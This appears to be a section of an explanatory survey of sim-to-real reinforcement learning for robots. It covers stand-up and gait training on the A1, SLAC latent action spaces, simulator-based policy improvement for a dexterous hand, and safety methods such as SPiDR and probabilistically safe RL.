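To train the stand-up policy, the researchers dropped a simulated A1 from about half a metre at the start of every attempt. They chose its orientation at random, with a roll of up to 135 degrees to either side, a pitch of up to 45 degrees, and any heading. The robot landed on its feet, on its side or nearly upside down.

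At first the robot earned reward only for rolling the right way up. Once it was upright, it also earned reward for matching a standing pose. An earlier project had needed one policy to roll the robot into a sitting position and another to make it stand, but here a single policy learned to do both. The robot rolled and jumped to its feet much faster than it did with the manufacturer's routine.

This policy was never trained on hardware, but it succeeded every time on the real A1, on grass, carpet, foam and a doormat with crevices. The manufacturer's routine also worked on hard surfaces but was less reliable on foam. Smith and colleagues reused this stand-up policy in *A Walk in the Park*.

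The simulated gaits failed on the same surfaces, and the paper doesn't analyse why standing up transferred so much better. One likely reason is that the robot can get up in many ways and try again if a foot slips, while a pacing robot has to place its feet correctly in every stride. The random drops also gave the policy more varied practice than walking on level ground would have.

This is a good use of a simulator because repeatedly dropping a real A1 from half a metre would probably break it long before it learned to stand.

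### Two hours on a lawn

On the lawn, the pretrained robot made very little progress when pacing forwards and tended to trip when pacing backwards. After less than two hours of operation, it paced steadily in both directions and rarely failed. Indoors, the pretrained robot twitched violently when side-stepping and fell before finishing the movement. On each of the three surfaces, the robot learned to side-step without stumbling in less than two and a half hours. These times include changing batteries and dealing with malfunctions.

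Smith and colleagues compared ten trials before the hardware training with ten after it. The robot's score rose on every surface, most on the lawn and the foam.

Even after pretraining in simulation, the side-stepping robot fell on every surface at first. Its early practice must have included many falls, but the paper reports the robot's scores during training and not how often it fell.

A broader simulation might have prevented some of this. The researchers examined this in a separate simulated test, comparing their method with RMA and another method that adapts to its surroundings. All the policies had trained on flat ground with varying friction, body mass, motor strength and delays. The two adaptive methods did well on similar ground but much worse on rugged or extremely slippery ground. The policy that continued learning also began badly there, then recovered.

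The researchers deliberately chose test conditions outside the range of the training. This puts RMA at a disadvantage, since its designers would normally try to include rough ground in training. The test shows what happens when the designers fail to anticipate a condition, but not how often that happens.

### One robot trained four ways

A table in *A Walk in the Park* makes it possible to compare four projects that trained the A1 with very different amounts of simulation:

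| Project | Simulated steps | Real steps | Time on the robot | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (RMA) | 1.2 billion | 0 | none | to walk on many kinds of ground |
| Smith and colleagues (2021) | 1 million | 22,500 | 1 hour | to improve a pacing gait |
| Wu and colleagues | 0 | 72,000 | 1 hour | to roll over, stand and walk |
| Smith and colleagues (2022) | 0 | 20,000 | 20 minutes | to walk slowly |

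The 2021 robot, pretrained for a million simulated steps, needed slightly more real steps than the 2022 robot, which started from scratch. This doesn't show that pretraining was useless, because the two robots learned different things. The 2022 robot could use any gait that moved it forwards, while the 2021 robot had to reproduce a dog's pace on surfaces where the simulated version had failed.

The RMA policy was also meant to handle many terrains without further training, whereas the robots that trained on hardware learned one surface at a time. A robot that learned to walk on mulch in 20 minutes may need another 20 minutes to learn the next surface.

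The steps also differ in length. The 2021 robot received 33 commands a second and the 2022 robot 20, so 22,500 steps are about 11 minutes of movement and 20,000 are about 17. The 2021 robot was therefore still for most of the hour, partly because its system, unlike the 2022 one, learned between attempts. Better software accounts for some of the improvement that, from the table, seems to come from training without a simulator.

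The zeros in the second column leave out the 2022 robot's simulated stand-up policy and tuning. The table also doesn't record falls, so it can't show whether pretraining protected the robot. A fairer test would train the same gait on the same floor, with and without simulated pretraining, and count the hardware failures. The failure count by Li and colleagues can't replace this test, because their failures happened in a simulator and their world model was pretrained throughout.

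### A menu of movements from a rough simulator

The 2021 project transferred whole gaits, so it needed a simulator that modeled those gaits realistically. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) aims to avoid this requirement. According to the paper, tuning an accurate simulator can take months, often for each new task, and sponges, marker ink and pouring water are still extremely hard to simulate.

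The robot, a Tiago with two arms on a mobile base, had to wipe a whiteboard, clean a table and sweep rubbish into a bag. The simulator contained only rough versions of the things around the robot, such as a board to touch and an obstacle to avoid. It had no ink and no reward for wiping.

In this simulator the robot learns a *latent action space*, which works like a menu of movements. Each choice consists of several settings, one for each thing the robot can affect, such as the position of its base or its contact with the table. A network called the decoder turns the settings into a sequence of joint movements. Its training maximises

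Σ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ · I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) ]

where Zᵢ is one setting, Sᵢ is the thing it should control, and S₋ᵢ is everything else. The letter I stands for *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The researchers recommend a small λ, such as 0.1, because some side effects are unavoidable.

In practice, one network predicts the setting from Sᵢ and another predicts it from S₋ᵢ. Suppose a setting has four possible values and is meant to control contact with the board. If the first network gives the correct value a probability of 0.8 and the second does no better than chance (0.25), the reward is ln 0.8 − 0.1 · ln 0.25 ≈ −0.08. If the setting also moves the base, the second network might also reach 0.8, and the reward would drop to about −0.20. Training therefore favours settings that each change only one thing.

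A further reward steers the decoder away from movements that could damage the robot. The task policy then trains entirely on the real Tiago, using its camera images, but it can only choose from the menu. According to *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026), a Robohub interview with Jiaheng Hu, the robot reached a success rate above 80% on each task within an hour, without any demonstrations to learn from.

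The protection resembles the narrow joint range that kept the A1 from thrashing about. A person set the A1's limits with a few numbers, which works for a robot near a standing pose. It would be much harder to write down all the safe ways for a robot with two arms and a moving base to lean on a table.

Hu told Robohub that safety isn't a worry because the action space is "pretrained to be always safe", but this claim is too strong. The decoder learned what is dangerous in a deliberately crude simulator, and the interview gives no count of collisions on hardware. The decoder's input is also limited, for example to the robot's joint positions and the location of the furniture. If it receives nothing else, it can't steer around somebody who steps in front of the whiteboard.

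### Improving a real policy in a simulator

Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*. They start with a policy learned from real demonstrations, improve it in simulation, and run the result on the robot without further practice. The title is a little misleading, because the method needs no new real-world experience but still needs the original demonstrations.

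The robot was a LEAP Hand, which has several fingers, on a Franka arm. Its original policy has the form

a = π(o, z)

where o is what the robot observes and z is a set of random numbers. For the same observation, one z might produce a slow grasp and another a quick one. The researchers freeze this policy and scan the real scene to build a simulator. They then train a second policy there to choose z. The hand can only make movements that the original policy could have produced by chance, but it can now choose the best of them every time. (The most successful version also adds a small correction to each movement.)

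Across eight tasks on the real robot, the average success rate rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best alternative reached 59.5%. Success at picking up a credit card rose from 10% to 80%, and at pouring a ball from 11% to 89%. The hand also needed 36.8% fewer steps to succeed.

The usual way to keep a simulated policy realistic is to penalise it for departing from the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tried five penalty weights on one task. The hand learned a dangerous strategy with a weight of 100 and kept the original policy's mistakes with a weight of 100,000. The best compromise, a weight of 10,000, raised success on hardware from 30% before training to 60%. Choosing z instead of using a penalty gave 100% success.

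The method can't produce a skill that is missing from the demonstrations. A policy that had learned to grasp bottles could learn to pinch a carrot because it already occasionally pinched bottles by the neck, but a policy that had only grasped cups could not.

Improving a policy in simulation also benefits from real mistakes. In one test, the researchers added 40 demonstrations in which a person deliberately missed, dropped or knocked a cube and then recovered. The original policy did no better with them, but the policy improved in simulation went from succeeding in 40% of trials to succeeding in all of them. *Recovery RL* also used failures staged by people, but to teach a critic to avoid them, while these demonstrations showed the hand how to recover.

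The restriction prevents unsafe actions only to the extent that the demonstrations avoid them. If the original policy sometimes squeezes too hard, the second policy can too, and training in simulation won't discourage this if the simulated object can't crack.

### How a simulator hides danger

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arm that has to reach a light bulb. In the real world, a barrier blocks the direct path, and the demonstrations go around it. The simulator doesn't contain the barrier, so a policy free to choose any movement learns to go straight for the bulb. It gets an excellent score in simulation but hits the barrier on the real robot. A less obvious mismatch, such as a small error in the simulated shape of the gripper, can have the same effect.

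Similarly, when the policy for the real hand was trained to push a ball with no restrictions on the simulated training, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball. This worked well in simulation because of the way the simulator computes contact, but it was unsafe on hardware.

Such errors do more harm in training than in an ordinary calculation, because a learner searches for whatever scores highest. If an error gives a dangerous shortcut a high score, the learner is likely to find it. The policies of Li and colleagues exploited errors in a world model in the same way.

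More practice in simulation doesn't help if the simulator keeps making the same error. For example, a wheeled robot braking in front of a wall has a stopping distance of v² / (2 · μ · g), where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m per second with a simulated friction of 0.8, it needs about 6 cm to stop. If it learns to brake 10 cm from the wall, it can complete a million simulated runs without a collision. On a real floor with a friction of 0.2, it needs about 25 cm and hits the wall every time.

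A safety critic trained in simulation can also overestimate danger. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one such critic took control from the A1's learning policy in three quarters of the steps. Overestimating danger wastes training time but is much less likely to break anything than underestimating it.

### Whether safety survives the transfer

The standard defence is *domain randomisation*, which varies the friction, masses and delays in the simulator so that the policy must cope with all of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this method is practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Averaging is one possible cause. If the braking robot hits the wall only on the most slippery tenth of the simulated floors, its average cost may still be within the budget.

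*SPiDR* uses the randomised simulators to estimate uncertainty about the real world and builds that uncertainty into the safety constraint, a caution reflected in the word "pessimistic" in its full name. As and colleagues offer a proof that the approach is safe and report that it stayed safe on two kinds of real robot. The method should help with the slippery tenth of the floors, but it can hardly account for a hazard that none of the simulators contains, such as the barrier in front of the light bulb.

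Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on keeping the policy within its limits throughout the simulated training. They tested their method on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Each update starts with the change ξ₀ that an ordinary algorithm, PPO, would make to the policy. The method then looks for

the change ξ closest to ξ₀, subject to α · V + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) · |ξ|² ≤ 0

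Here V measures safety and is negative while the policy is within its limit. ∇V describes how V changes with the policy. The positive numbers α and β set how cautious the updates are.

Suppose the policy has only one adjustable parameter, with α = β = 1 and ∇V = 2. If V is −1, the policy is well within its limit and the parameter may rise by up to 0.45. If V is −0.1, it may rise by at most 0.05. Learning slows as the policy approaches the limit, much as a control barrier function slows an arm near a wall.

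The G1 learned to walk with its torso at least 67 cm high and its roll and pitch limited, to squat without going below 40 cm, and to crawl with its head and torso no higher than 20 cm. In simulation, the method violated its constraints in far fewer episodes than PPO alone. In squatting, PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe, but the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task. The Minitaur's tilt penalty had needed similar tuning.

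The method comes with a theorem that limits violations during training, with high probability. Mestres and colleagues openly list assumptions that their experiments don't meet. One is the number of simulated attempts needed for every update, which must be at least

2 · d · B² · ln(4d/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of weights in the policy network, B limits the size of the estimates, ε is the permitted error and δ the accepted chance of failure. With 100,000 weights and invented values of B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 320 million attempts for a single update. The theorem also applies to the physics that generated the training data. For these policies that was a simulator, so even perfect compliance would leave the real G1 outside the guarantee.

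The trained policies ran on both robots without further learning. The G1 squatted and crawled, and the drone stayed inside its arena and avoided obstacles, including two that approached it. The plotted violation rates all come from simulated training, so the hardware runs show that a limit learned in simulation can hold on a real robot, but not how often it fails.
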